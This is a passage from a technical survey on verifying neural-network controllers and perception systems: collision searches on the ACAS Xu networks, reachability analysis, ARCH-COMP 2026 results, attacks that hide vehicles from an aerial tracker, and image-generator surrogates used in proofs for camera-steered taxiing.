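Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether an aircraft that follows the advice can still collide. Their assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship also keeps its speed and obeys every advisory instantly and exactly, and the sensors are perfect. A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The aircraft start every encounter more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range.

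They started from all possible collisions and worked back in time. First they divided the collision states into cells by position, heading and speed, and paired every cell with each possible last advisory. With cells 500 feet, 1.5 degrees and 100 feet per second wide, this gave 1,267,200 cases. For each case the search repeats three steps:

1. Take the last advisory, say a weak right turn, and compute where both aircraft must have been one second earlier. While the rate of turn is constant, a matrix describes the motion over one second, and its inverse gives the earlier states exactly.
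2. Run the networks on those earlier states, and discard the states for which they would have given different advice.
3. If a remaining state lies beyond 60,760 feet, the search has found a path from normal flight to a collision. If no state remains, this collision cannot happen. Otherwise, go back another second.

The second step would require infinitely many runs, because each set contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran therefore changed the system to a quantised version, which rounds each state to a fixed value for its cell before passing it to the network. One run then gives the network's output for every state in the cell. This avoids computing bounds through the layers, and the size and type of the network hardly matter. The method works only with few state variables, because each additional variable multiplies the number of cells.

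A proof obtained this way applies to the quantised system, not the original. A counterexample can be checked by simulating the encounter with the original networks from the same starting state. If the aircraft don't collide, the search continues with smaller cells.

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds and usually found a collision within a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The original networks failed in the same encounters. In one encounter, the ownship flies at 114 feet per second while the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, roughly the speed of sound. The two would pass about 4,300 feet apart on their initial courses. But when the intruder is 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for most of a minute, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

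In another collision, the intruder is much slower, flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and θ jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

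They did obtain a proof for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the quantised system. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision when using the original networks.

Random simulation would have revealed some of the problem. Under the same favourable assumptions, 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude produced 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation changed, the average was 0.07, so most batches of that size contained no collisions. None of the collisions in 300 million simulations involved an ownship faster than 453 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

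### Why the two results are compatible

Each of the ten properties covers a single evaluation of one network, for inputs within a limited range. The encounter in which the intruder approaches from behind never enters any of these ranges. At equal altitude, the properties apply only if the ownship is at least eight times as fast as the intruder, or if the intruder is flying in almost exactly the opposite direction.

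Extending the ranges would not be enough, because correct advice may come too late. Property 3 covers head-on encounters at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the ownship flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The aircraft are less than a second from meeting, and a strong turn moves the ownship less than 25 feet sideways in that time, so if they are at the same altitude, a near collision is certain. The proof correctly shows that the network satisfies the property by advising a turn, but whether the system prevents the collision depends on what it advised during the preceding minute and how the aircraft responded.

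Bak and Tran's result doesn't show that ACAS Xu as standardised is unsafe, because they analysed a compressed version of an early prototype, and the industry standard, DO-386, came out of further development. They also ran only the networks, not the lookup table that the networks compress, so the fault may lie in the compression or in the original policy. The original policy is a real possibility, since *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe. A counterexample is also weak evidence of how often a failure would occur. Many of the counterexamples involve extreme differences in speed, and a system can prevent far more collisions than it causes. Still, a system that steers an aircraft into a collision even with perfect sensors and instant obedience has a serious defect.

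Compression errors are fairly simple to fix. Christensen and colleagues compare the network with the original table at every grid point and store the table's entry wherever the two differ. They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical advice. Their best networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and a small table supplied the rest. The network and small table together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for HCAS, and more than ten times less for VCAS. The combined system is guaranteed to match the original table at the grid points, so it also repeats any advice there that leads to a collision.

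### Forward reachability and why the error grows

Most closed-loop verifiers work forward in time, as in the braking example. They bound the network's output over a set of states, compute the set of states the system can reach one step later, and repeat from that set.

The verifier must store each set in a form it can handle, which can introduce error even when the motion is simple. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin, and the starting set is the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. After one step, the square stands on a corner and reaches √2, about 1.41, along each axis. A verifier that can store only boxes aligned with the axes must enclose it in the box from −√2 to √2 on both axes. The next step rotates this box, including the corners that no real state can reach, and the new enclosing box extends from −2 to 2.

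Each step multiplies the box's width by √2. After ten steps, the box is (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times the square's area. The true set stays the same size and, after turning 450 degrees, coincides with the starting square.

The verifier can reduce the overestimate by splitting the starting square into 32 × 32 smaller ones. Each grows to the size of the original square in ten steps, and together they extend at most twice as far as the true set. This takes 1,024 separate calculations. With four state variables, the same division would take about a million.

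A zonotope would remove the error in this example, because it can rotate without needing a larger enclosure and so would fit the square exactly at every step. But a neural network and curved motion require new approximations at each step, and their errors carry into every later step. The verifier also loses precision if it doesn't track which action belongs to which state. It may then combine a fast car with the gentle braking that the network outputs for a slow one. With discrete advisories, a set of states can also cross the boundary between two advisories, and the verifier must then compute what happens under each.

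Bak and Tran avoided this growth by inverting the motion exactly and running the networks instead of bounding them. They compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of HCAS at fixed speeds, which had needed 74 million pieces and 227 processor-hours. Their method took 61 seconds, or at most about two processor-hours, at the same speeds and with larger networks. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the forward method can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay and doesn't require rounded inputs.

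*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* also avoids the repeated steps, by using a logical proof of which actions keep the system safe in each state. The verifier then only needs to show that the network always chooses one of those actions, and the guarantee has no time limit. The difficulty is finding a rule for allowed actions that is provably safe and still permits what a reasonable network does.

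### The 2026 closed-loop competition

In the latest round of ARCH-COMP's closed-loop category, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). No tool attempted all 12 in their original form.

One benchmark, VerticalCAS, advises pilots to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The vertical distance between the aircraft must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps. Pilots may respond to an advisory with different accelerations, but for simplicity the tools always used either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

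With the middle value, CORA proved the property for the two slower descents and found violations for the two faster ones. With the worst value, it could prove the property only for the slowest descent. Each result took less than a quarter of a second. CROWN-Reach gave the same results. JuliaReach was run only with the middle value, and its results also matched.

No advice could have satisfied the requirement at the two faster rates, so the violations there don't mean that the networks gave bad advice. The strongest acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and pulls up this hard from the first moment, it is only 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds. The violations are also not collisions, because the aircraft are still 15 to 24 seconds from meeting horizontally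 during these ten steps.

The table shows how the tools did on some of the other benchmarks. A dash means that Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s | – |
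| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
| Pole balanced on a cart | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | undecided | – | – |
| Robot navigation, standard training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s | proved, 33 s |

No tool did best on every benchmark. CORA proved the quadrotor's property a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, but CORA could not determine whether the double pendulum's property held. The results for immrax are not directly comparable because it models the controller as reacting continuously, whereas the controller in the benchmarks measures the state at intervals and holds its action in between. This difference can reverse the result. For the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other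 three tools proved the property.

The balanced pole shows how verification gets harder over many steps. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to 40 percent of its original width in every dimension.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that decreases as it approaches another spacecraft. Simulations suggest that it stays below the limit, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably over the 40-second horizon. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set adds to the difficulty because, at its tightest corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so even a slight over-approximation includes a violation. JuliaReach proved the property in 7 seconds once it had halved the range of starting velocities,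 which widened the margin at that corner to about 0.2 metres per second.

These results have barely changed in a year, whereas *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) still recorded speed-ups of up to a factor of ten. The 2026 round reused the 12 benchmarks from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025), and the returning tools decided essentially the same instances. NNV, one of the five tools in 2025, did not take part. JuliaReach became faster on several problems, cutting its time on one from 232 to 66 seconds. The controllers remain small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

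### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The largest reduction in computation time in the table comes from changing the controller. The navigation benchmark has two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Both must steer a robot past an obstacle and into a goal region within 6 seconds. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the conventionally trained network, but 2.3 seconds for the other.

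The second network was trained using sets. Conventional training adjusts a network's parameters according to its output for individual inputs. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) encloses all outputs that small changes to an input can produce, then adjusts the parameters to shrink this set and bring it closer to the desired answer. Smaller output sets make the network less sensitive to changes in its input and reduce the error carried into the next step of a closed loop. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. It found that training against deliberately misleading inputs, a common alternative, improved robustness only against the attack used in training.

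The factor of 180 is probably not typical, because CORA's developers also devised the training method and CROWN-Reach gained only a factor of six. But all four tools proved the property for the robust controller, while only two proved it for the conventional one. Engineers who can still choose how to train a network may therefore gain more from that choice than from a better verifier. Sasaki and colleagues don't report whether the robust controller steers less well.

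Every controller in the competition receives the system's state directly, and no benchmark includes a camera or a perception network. The cruise control, for example, gets the exact distance to the car ahead and its relative speed. Bak and Tran also assumed exact state information for ACAS Xu. A verifier could allow for sensor error by giving the controller a wider set of inputs at each step, but this would loosen its bounds further, and someone would first have to establish how large the error can be.

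## Vehicle tracking from the air: a detector network feeding a Kalman filter

The verifiers in the previous section started from exact positions and speeds. The aerial vehicle tracker from the first section has to extract these from images. If its neural networks miss the car it is following, its Kalman filter may start tracking a different one.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, tested this tracker by altering its images. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics*, then turned the question into a verification problem. A longer 2024 journal paper by much the same group, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, extended the method.

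### From aerial video to a track

The video comes from the Wright-Patterson Air Force Base dataset of 2009. It joins the views of six airborne cameras into images of 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, which cover about 35 square kilometres. One pixel therefore spans about half a metre of ground, and a car fills less than 10 by 10 pixels. A new image arrives every 0.8 seconds, and the tracker processes it in four steps:

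1. The software aligns the previous four or five images with the new one, merges them into a background image and keeps the patches where the new image differs from the background.
2. A neural network examines each patch in a window of 21 by 21 pixels, both in the new image and in the three before it, and decides whether it shows a moving vehicle. This removes false alarms caused by changing light, poor alignment and tall buildings that seem to shift as the aircraft moves.
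3. If a patch may contain several vehicles, or only part of one, another network marks the positions of the vehicles in it.
4. A Kalman filter, whose state consists of the tracked car's position and velocity, takes the detection nearest to its prediction as its measurement.

The filter accepts a detection only inside its gate, a region around the predicted position that extends two standard deviations of the innovation in each direction. If the gate is empty, the filter skips the correction, so its uncertainty grows and the next gate is wider. With the noise settings that Sun and colleagues suggest, and one image as the unit of time, the filter's formulas give a gate that settles at about 17 pixels, or 9 metres, in each direction. One missed detection widens it to 25 pixels and two widen it to 34, so it is more likely to contain another car.

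Sun and colleagues used DeepConcolic, a program that generates test inputs for neural networks, to hide vehicles from the detector in one to four successive images on tracks of up to 30 images. Some attacks diverted the track, while in other cases it returned to the right car by itself. On one track, an attack on images 5 and 6 did more damage than an attack on images 11 and 12. Altering images 9 and 10 caused a larger deviation than altering images 9, 10 and 11, so a longer attack was not always worse. How far the track goes wrong therefore doesn't depend only on the network's weaknesses.

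### A tree of attacked tracks

The verification model starts from one recorded track and covers the ways that track could have changed if an attacker had altered the images. The attacker knows the filter's parameters. An alteration can change the network's output from "vehicle" to "no vehicle", but it cannot add a detection or move one.

The model is the tree from the first section, in which each state is a pair (sₖ, Pₖ) of estimate and covariance, with one branch for every detection near the predicted position. Each branch has a cost, because an attacker who wants the filter to take a more distant detection must hide all the nearer ones:

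cost of making the filter take detection j = sum of π(i) over all detections i nearer to the prediction than j

Here π(i) is the size of the image alteration that hides detection i. Suppose the tracked car is 2 pixels from the prediction, two other cars are 9 and 14 pixels away, and π is 6, 4 and 5 for the three cars in that order. If the image is unaltered, the filter uses the tracked car. An attacker can make it use the car at 9 pixels by hiding the tracked car, which takes an alteration of 6, or the car at 14 pixels by hiding both nearer cars, which takes a total of 10. Hiding all three takes 15, and the filter then skips its correction.

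Let dₖ be the deviation of an attacked track from the original at step k, let φ be the total cost of the attack and let e be the last step. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* defines two quantities:

robustness = the smallest φ of any attacked track with d₀ + d₁ + … + dₑ > ε₁

resilience = the smallest value of max dₖ of any attacked track with dₑ > ε₂

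The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are set in advance. The tracker has the robustness property for a threshold θ if its robustness is greater than θ, and the same goes for resilience.

Robustness measures how much an attacker must alter the input to spoil the track as a whole. Resilience measures how far the track can stray and still return by the last step, regardless of how much the attacker alters the input. A tracker that is easy to disturb but always recovers the vehicle has low robustness and high resilience. The paper argues that the two notions coincide for a single pass through a network because there is no time to recover.

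### Searching the tree

The algorithm lists every track in the tree and picks the minimum. It starts just before the attack, follows every possible choice of detection at each attacked step, and then continues each track to the end without interference. In the experiments, tracks had up to 20 steps (16 seconds of video), and attacks began between steps 4 and 12 and lasted one to four steps. With three choices per step, an attack on four steps produces 81 tracks, while an attack on all 20 would produce about 3.5 billion.

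An algorithm that is much faster in every case is unlikely, because the paper proves that the robustness problem is NP-complete. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks for the best selection of items within a limit, where each item has a weight and a value. Each item becomes one step of the track. When an attacker selects an item, its value is added to the attack's total and its weight to the deviation. Finding the attack with the lowest total value that pushes the deviation past a limit therefore amounts to solving a knapsack problem.

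This proof lets costs and deviations take any values, whereas a real tracker may only produce easier cases. However, the usual shortcut for knapsack problems doesn't work for the tracker. This shortcut merges selections with the same total weight, but two different histories generally leave a Kalman filter with different estimates, so the algorithm can't merge them. The paper calls its method practical because it works offline on recorded video. It leaves for future work a version fast enough to use during operation.

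### Seventeen tracks from one scene

For one scene, the paper lists all 17 tracks in the tree, the original and 16 attacked ones. Eight of the attacked tracks appear here in order of cost. The deviations are presumably in pixels.

| Cost of the attack | Sum of deviations | Largest deviation | Deviation at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 |
| 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 |
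| 9.91 | 115.58 | 26.05 | 0.06 |
| 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 |
| 11.82 | 2,430.17 | 220.95 | 210.13 |
| 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 |
| 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 |
| 20.32 | 529.99 | 53.65 | 53.65 |

Ten of the 16 attacked tracks returned almost exactly to the original. The paper gives the tracker's robustness as 6.81 and its resilience as 53.65. The robustness is the same for any tolerance ε₁ from 24.75 to just below 530.24, and the resilience is the same for any tolerance ε₂ from 0.07 to just below 53.65.

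Attacks with a higher cost don't reliably do more damage. An attack with a cost of 12.63 moved the track by less than 5 pixels, while one with a cost of 11.65 moved it by 937 pixels, or about 500 metres. The attack with the highest cost, 20.32, did no more harm than the one with a cost of 6.81.

The paper defines the largest deviation as the largest during the attack, but its published figures seem to take the maximum over the whole track. In five of the six tracks that did not recover, the reported largest deviation equals the deviation at the last step, long after the attack. In the three tracks that ended about 937 pixels away, the sum of all deviations is less than six times the final one, so the deviation must still have been growing after the attack ended. If the maximum was taken over the whole track, the resilience figure of 53.65 measures how far from the car the tracker ended up,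 and a much smaller displacement may have been enough to make it lose the car.

### What "no cheaper attack" means

If the computed robustness exceeds θ, the paper presents this as a guarantee that "no attacker can succeed with less cost than θ". Whether that holds depends on the costs π(i), which come from two programs that search for attacks, DeepConcolic and DeepFool. DeepFool moves an image step by step towards the nearest point at which the network's answer is estimated to change. Both programs can show that an alteration of a certain size works, but not that all smaller ones would fail.

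Let c(i) be the size of the smallest alteration that hides detection i. The attack programs return some π(i) ≥ c(i), so every size in the table is an upper bound, and so is the robustness of 6.81. The method's counterexamples are genuine, so the attack it found, of size 6.81, refutes the requirement that no attack of size 8 or less spoils the track. But the method is not sound, because it would report the same requirement for attacks of size 5 or less as proved, even though a better attack program might find one of size 4.

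For the recorded scene and the kind of attack considered, the enumeration covers every choice of detection the filter could make. Only the values used for c(i), the size of the smallest alteration that hides detection i, are unreliable. A verifier for single networks could instead supply certified lower bounds, ℓ(i) ≤ c(i), by proving that no alteration up to size ℓ(i) hides detection i. If the smallest damaging attack still exceeds θ when computed with these lower bounds, the property is proved. Running the search once with lower bounds and once with upper bounds would bracket the true robustness, leaving only thresholds between the two results undecided.

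In the example with three cars, suppose a verifier certifies that hiding the two nearest cars requires perturbations of at least 3 and 2.5. The smallest total perturbation that makes the filter take the third car then lies between 5.5 and 10.

The computation looks feasible. The classifying network takes 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 input values, about half as many as the competition's smallest photographs contain. Each vehicle in a given image needs only one lower bound, however many tracks pass through it. The total is less than five hours for six vehicles near the track in each of four images, with seven proof attempts per vehicle at 100 seconds each. An attempt that runs out of time only leaves the bound lower than it could have been.

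However, the lower bounds can be added only if hiding each detection takes a separate alteration. Two cars in neighbouring lanes are less than a window's width apart, so their windows overlap and a single alteration might hide both. An altered image also remains part of the classifier's input for the next three steps, and part of the background for four or five, so one alteration might hide a car several times. Without further analysis, the only safe lower bound for hiding several detections is the largest of the individual bounds, which is 3 in the example rather than 5.5. A tighter bound would require a proof about several windows and several images at once. The proof would also have to include the background subtraction, because an attacker could make a car so similar to the road that the network never receives its patch.

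### How the filter passes on measurement errors

The tree covers one recorded scene. To say something about all scenes, one can instead assume a limit on the detector's error and work out how large the tracking error can become. Let xₖ be the true state, which the filter doesn't know, and eₖ = xₖ − sₖ the error of its estimate. The true state and the measurement follow

xₖ = F xₖ₋₁ + wₖ  and  zₖ = H xₖ + vₖ

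where wₖ is the disturbance of the motion and vₖ the error of the measurement. The filter predicts ŝₖ = F sₖ₋₁, so the error of the prediction is

xₖ − ŝₖ = F eₖ₋₁ + wₖ

The innovation is the same error as seen through the measurement, plus the measurement's own error:

yₖ = zₖ − H ŝₖ = H (F eₖ₋₁ + wₖ) + vₖ

The filter adds K yₖ to its prediction, which leaves

eₖ = (I − K H)(F eₖ₋₁ + wₖ) − K vₖ

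The factor I − K H shrinks the old error, while the last term lets in a share of the new measurement's error. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, F = H = 1 and the gain K is constant. If |vₖ| ≤ ε and |wₖ| ≤ w̄ at every step, then

|eₖ| ≤ (1 − K)(|eₖ₋₁| + w̄) + K ε

Repeating this step brings the bound ever closer to the value E that it leaves unchanged:

E = (1 − K)(E + w̄) + K ε,  so  E = ε + (1 − K) w̄ / K

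No smaller bound exists, because the error approaches E if every measurement is wrong by ε in one direction and every disturbance pushes by w̄ in the other.

So in the worst case, filtering doesn't reduce the measurement error at all. A small K makes E larger, because the filter then reacts slowly to real changes. It helps only if the measurement errors are independent from step to step. Without disturbances, independent errors with standard deviation σ give the estimate a standard deviation of σ√(K / (2 − K)). For K = 1/4 and σ = 3 metres this is about 1.1 metres, whereas the constant error of 3 metres in the braking example eventually shifts the estimate by the full 3 metres. A proof that has to hold for every permitted sequence of errors must cover the constant one, so it can't rely on averaging to reduce the error unless it also limits how the errors relate to each other over time.

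A filter that also estimates velocity, as the tracker does, can do even worse. With the settings suggested by Sun and colleagues, the gain for position settles at about two thirds, and measurement errors of up to ε can cause a position error of about 1.24ε, even without disturbance. The worst sequence is roughly a steady error in one direction that switches to the other for the last three images. By then the filter has estimated a false velocity, which adds to the effect of the new errors.

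### When the nearest detection is another car

The bound E assumes that every measurement comes from the tracked car. If the filter takes a detection of a different car, vₖ becomes the gap between the two cars instead of a small error in locating the tracked one, and |vₖ| ≤ ε fails.

In the one-dimensional case, it is possible to calculate how much space prevents this. The prediction is off by at most E + w̄, so the tracked car's own detection lies within E + w̄ + ε of it. If every other car stays at least a distance D from the tracked one, their detections lie at least D − (E + w̄) − ε from the prediction. The tracked car's detection is certain to be the nearest if

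D > 2(E + w̄ + ε) = 4ε + 2w̄ / K

With invented but plausible values of ε = 2 pixels, w̄ = 1 pixel and K = 2/3, the other cars must stay more than 11 pixels away, or about 6 metres. Cars in the next lane are closer than that, so ordinary traffic breaks the condition. The network must also detect the tracked car in every image. If it misses the car while another is inside the gate, the filter uses the other car's position, however accurate the network's positions are. If the gate is empty, the error only grows by up to w̄ per missed image, which a proof can account for.

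After a switch to the wrong car, the recursion still holds for that car, and the filter tracks it to within E. The error relative to the original car is roughly the distance between the two cars, so it grows if they move apart. Nothing inside the filter reveals the mistake, because the innovations are as small as before and the covariance shrinks as usual.

The tracker can still recover from an attack by luck. In one of the paper's examples, an attack at step 8 makes the filter switch to a car in the opposite lane. The estimated velocity still points in the original direction, so the next prediction moves ahead while the oncoming car drives out of the gate. By step 12, the track is back on the right car. The motion model would not give this protection if the other car were travelling in the same direction at a similar speed, because that car would stay inside the gate.

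### Filters for the neighbours, and an alarm

In response to the counterexamples, *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* improves the tracker by running a separate Kalman filter for each vehicle near the target. At every step, the tracker computes how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction, then assigns detections to filters one to one, starting with the most likely pair. If an attacker hides the target, the neighbours' detections are already assigned to other filters, so the target's filter skips its correction and keeps predicting straight-line motion until the car reappears.

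The group also added a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the filter's uncertainty about the position increases. In normal operation, this uncertainty decreases and then levels off. With the settings above, a single skipped correction triples the variance of the position, so the increase is easy to detect.

The two measures complement each other because the extra filters turn most wrong associations into skipped corrections, which set off the alarm. In the scene with 17 tracks, they eliminated all 16 attacked tracks, and the paper reports the new robustness as infinite.

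That result holds for this scene and for attacks that only hide vehicles. The alarm doesn't restore tracking of the hidden car, so the figure counts an attack as defeated once someone could notice it. The monitor can't distinguish an attack from a car passing under a bridge, because its signal depends only on whether the filter made a correction. An attacker who could make the network accept a false detection as a vehicle would give the filter a measurement at every step, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Background subtraction produces many false detections that the network has to reject, but the attack model doesn't include them.

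A neighbouring car gets an extra filter only after the detector has seen it in two successive images without assigning it to any track. Until then, the target's filter can still switch to following that car. The paper also reports that the method works less well on bends, where the filter's straight-line prediction leaves the road.

Resilience remained at 53.65. Once the filter has switched to a distant car, it retains no information about the first. The paper suggests using the vehicles' appearance and a map of the roads to find the first car again.

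### What a joint proof has to cover

A proof that covers the network and filter together, and holds for more than one recording, needs more variables than a proof about the car alone. The true state has n numbers, the estimate has another n, and the symmetric covariance matrix adds n(n + 1)/2. For the tracker, n = 4, so the total is 4 + 4 + 10 = 18. Because its settings treat the two image directions identically and independently, the covariance needs only three numbers, which reduces the total to 11. If the filter uses a constant gain, the covariance drops out and 8 variables remain. Each neighbouring car adds its own position and velocity and, in the improved design, its own filter.

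The covariance is easier to handle than the count suggests, because it depends on which images led to a correction and not on what the filter measured. From a given starting value, it has at most 2ᵏ possible values after k images, and a verifier can treat these as separate cases.

The recursion for eₖ can avoid most of this by following only the four numbers of the error, but only if the same limit on vₖ holds everywhere. A network's error depends on what the camera sees, and therefore on where the car is, which brings the true state back into the calculation. In a closed loop, such as a car that brakes according to the filter's estimate, the true state also depends on past estimates. The braking example from the first section then has seven variables, with two for the true state, two for the estimate and three for the covariance. Dividing each into 32 intervals, as with the rotating square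 in the previous section, would give 34 billion cells.

By the recursion, a proof about the network would need to show that, for every image the camera may take along the way, the network detects the tracked car and places it within ε of its true position. The traffic also has to leave enough space around the car. Certified bounds around recorded images are not enough for such a proof because they don't cover every image the camera may take.

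There seems to be no published proof of this kind, even from 2025 or 2026. Evangelidis and Parker verify the filter alone in *Quantitative Verification of Kalman Filters*. They build a probabilistic model of its operation to measure how well it withstands numerical instability and errors in its motion model. Their sensor readings are noisy but don't come from a neural network. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* mentions one other attempt to model learned estimators, which uses probabilistic transition systems but includes no experiments.

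Recent work tends to measure the network's error instead of proving a limit on it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it infeasible to apply reachability analysis directly to neural perception, because the available models of perception are either inaccurate or too complex. It and its predecessor, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), derive a statistical bound on the error from data and pass it to a verifier, which computes the reachable states of the rest of the system. Lindemann and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the output of the Kalman filter itself, calibrated on recorded trajectories, and note that the same approach works for learned estimators that process camera, lidar or radar data. For the aerial tracker,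 such a bound would include wrong associations to the extent that they occur in the recordings, but it would not hold against an attacker who chooses which cars to hide.

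## Steering an aircraft on the ground by camera: three ways to replace the camera in a proof

The aerial tracker only observed the traffic below it, but an aircraft that steers by camera changes what the camera records next. One bad reading can cause a turn that leads to more unusual images and worse readings. Several groups have analysed such a system, all by replacing the camera with something a verifier can handle.

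The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in the X-Plane flight simulator, taxiing at 5 metres per second down a runway of Grant County International Airport. A camera on its right wing takes images of the runway. From each image, a perception network estimates the sideways offset p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline, in degrees. A proportional law turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

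φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

The aircraft is 5 metres long between its front and back wheels, so during a time step of δ seconds it moves by

p ← p + 5δ sin θ  and  θ ← θ + δ tan φ

where the change in θ comes out in radians. The main requirement is that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline, where the runway ends.

The steering law itself causes little difficulty. With exact readings and small angles, deviations shrink at about 20 percent a second. The difficulty lies in the camera and the network, which together turn the aircraft's position into estimates.

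### An image generator in place of the camera

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce the images. They collected 10,000 simulator images from random positions up to 11 metres off the centreline, with heading errors up to 30 degrees, all from the same 200 metres of runway. They shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the format the controller uses. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the originals were colour images of 200 by 360 pixels, so shrinking them reduced 216,000 numbers to 128.

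The generator takes p, θ and two other numbers between −1 and 1, and outputs an image. Those two numbers account for everything else that varies along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. During training, a third network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that this network mistakes for real ones. Most verifiers could not handle the convolutional generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it.

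The output of the generator is the input of the controller's network, so the two can be joined end to end. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and two of them are the aircraft's state. From there the analysis resembles the one for ACAS Xu:

1. Divide the states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image can cause.
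3. Compute where the aircraft can be one time step later, and list all the cells that this region touches.
4. Mark every cell beyond 10 metres as a failure. Then mark every cell from which the aircraft can reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can never leave the runway, however long it taxis. A marked cell is unresolved rather than proved unsafe, because step 3 over-approximates the motion. The analysis proved the aircraft safe at every offset within the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. The unresolved cells on the runway lie near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. Many of them must be real failures. For example, an aircraft 9 metres off the centreline and pointing 20 degrees outwards will cross the edge before this steering law can turn it back, even with exact readings.

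Katz and colleagues also followed the reachable set forward from all offsets within the runway and headings within 10 degrees of straight. After 16 seconds it had shrunk to a small region around the centreline and then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays there indefinitely. This second result does not imply the first, because under the equations above, an aircraft that starts 9.9 metres from the centreline and points 10 degrees outwards crosses the edge by about 30 centimetres before it returns.

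Both guarantees hold for every sequence of images that the generator can produce, including sequences in which the dashes jump from one image to the next. They are stronger than necessary in that respect. They don't cover images the generator can't produce, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and other times of day to future work.

They had to decide by hand which generated images the proof should cover. In a first round of verification, they found that the generator often produced odd artefacts when its two extra inputs were near their limits, so they restricted both inputs to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36 percent of the possible pairs. The decision is defensible because the discarded images did not look like a runway, but the proof still depends on that choice.

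A poor generator can even make the proof easier. One version that Katz and colleagues trained produced only images from between the dashes, so the controller never had to handle images with dashes. To detect such gaps, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce, where a distance of 1 corresponds to one pixel changing from black to white. The faulty version did clearly worse on this measure than the one they used. In the version they used, the worst match differed only slightly in the angle of the edge line.

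This measure has two weaknesses. It uses the same images the generator was trained on, so it may be too favourable. More importantly, the proof does not cover a real image that is only close to a generated one, because a small change in the pixels can cause a large change in the network's output.

Katz and colleagues give no running time, but the results on the taxiing benchmark in the 2026 competition showed that this part of the work now takes little computing time.

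### A table of error rates in place of camera and network

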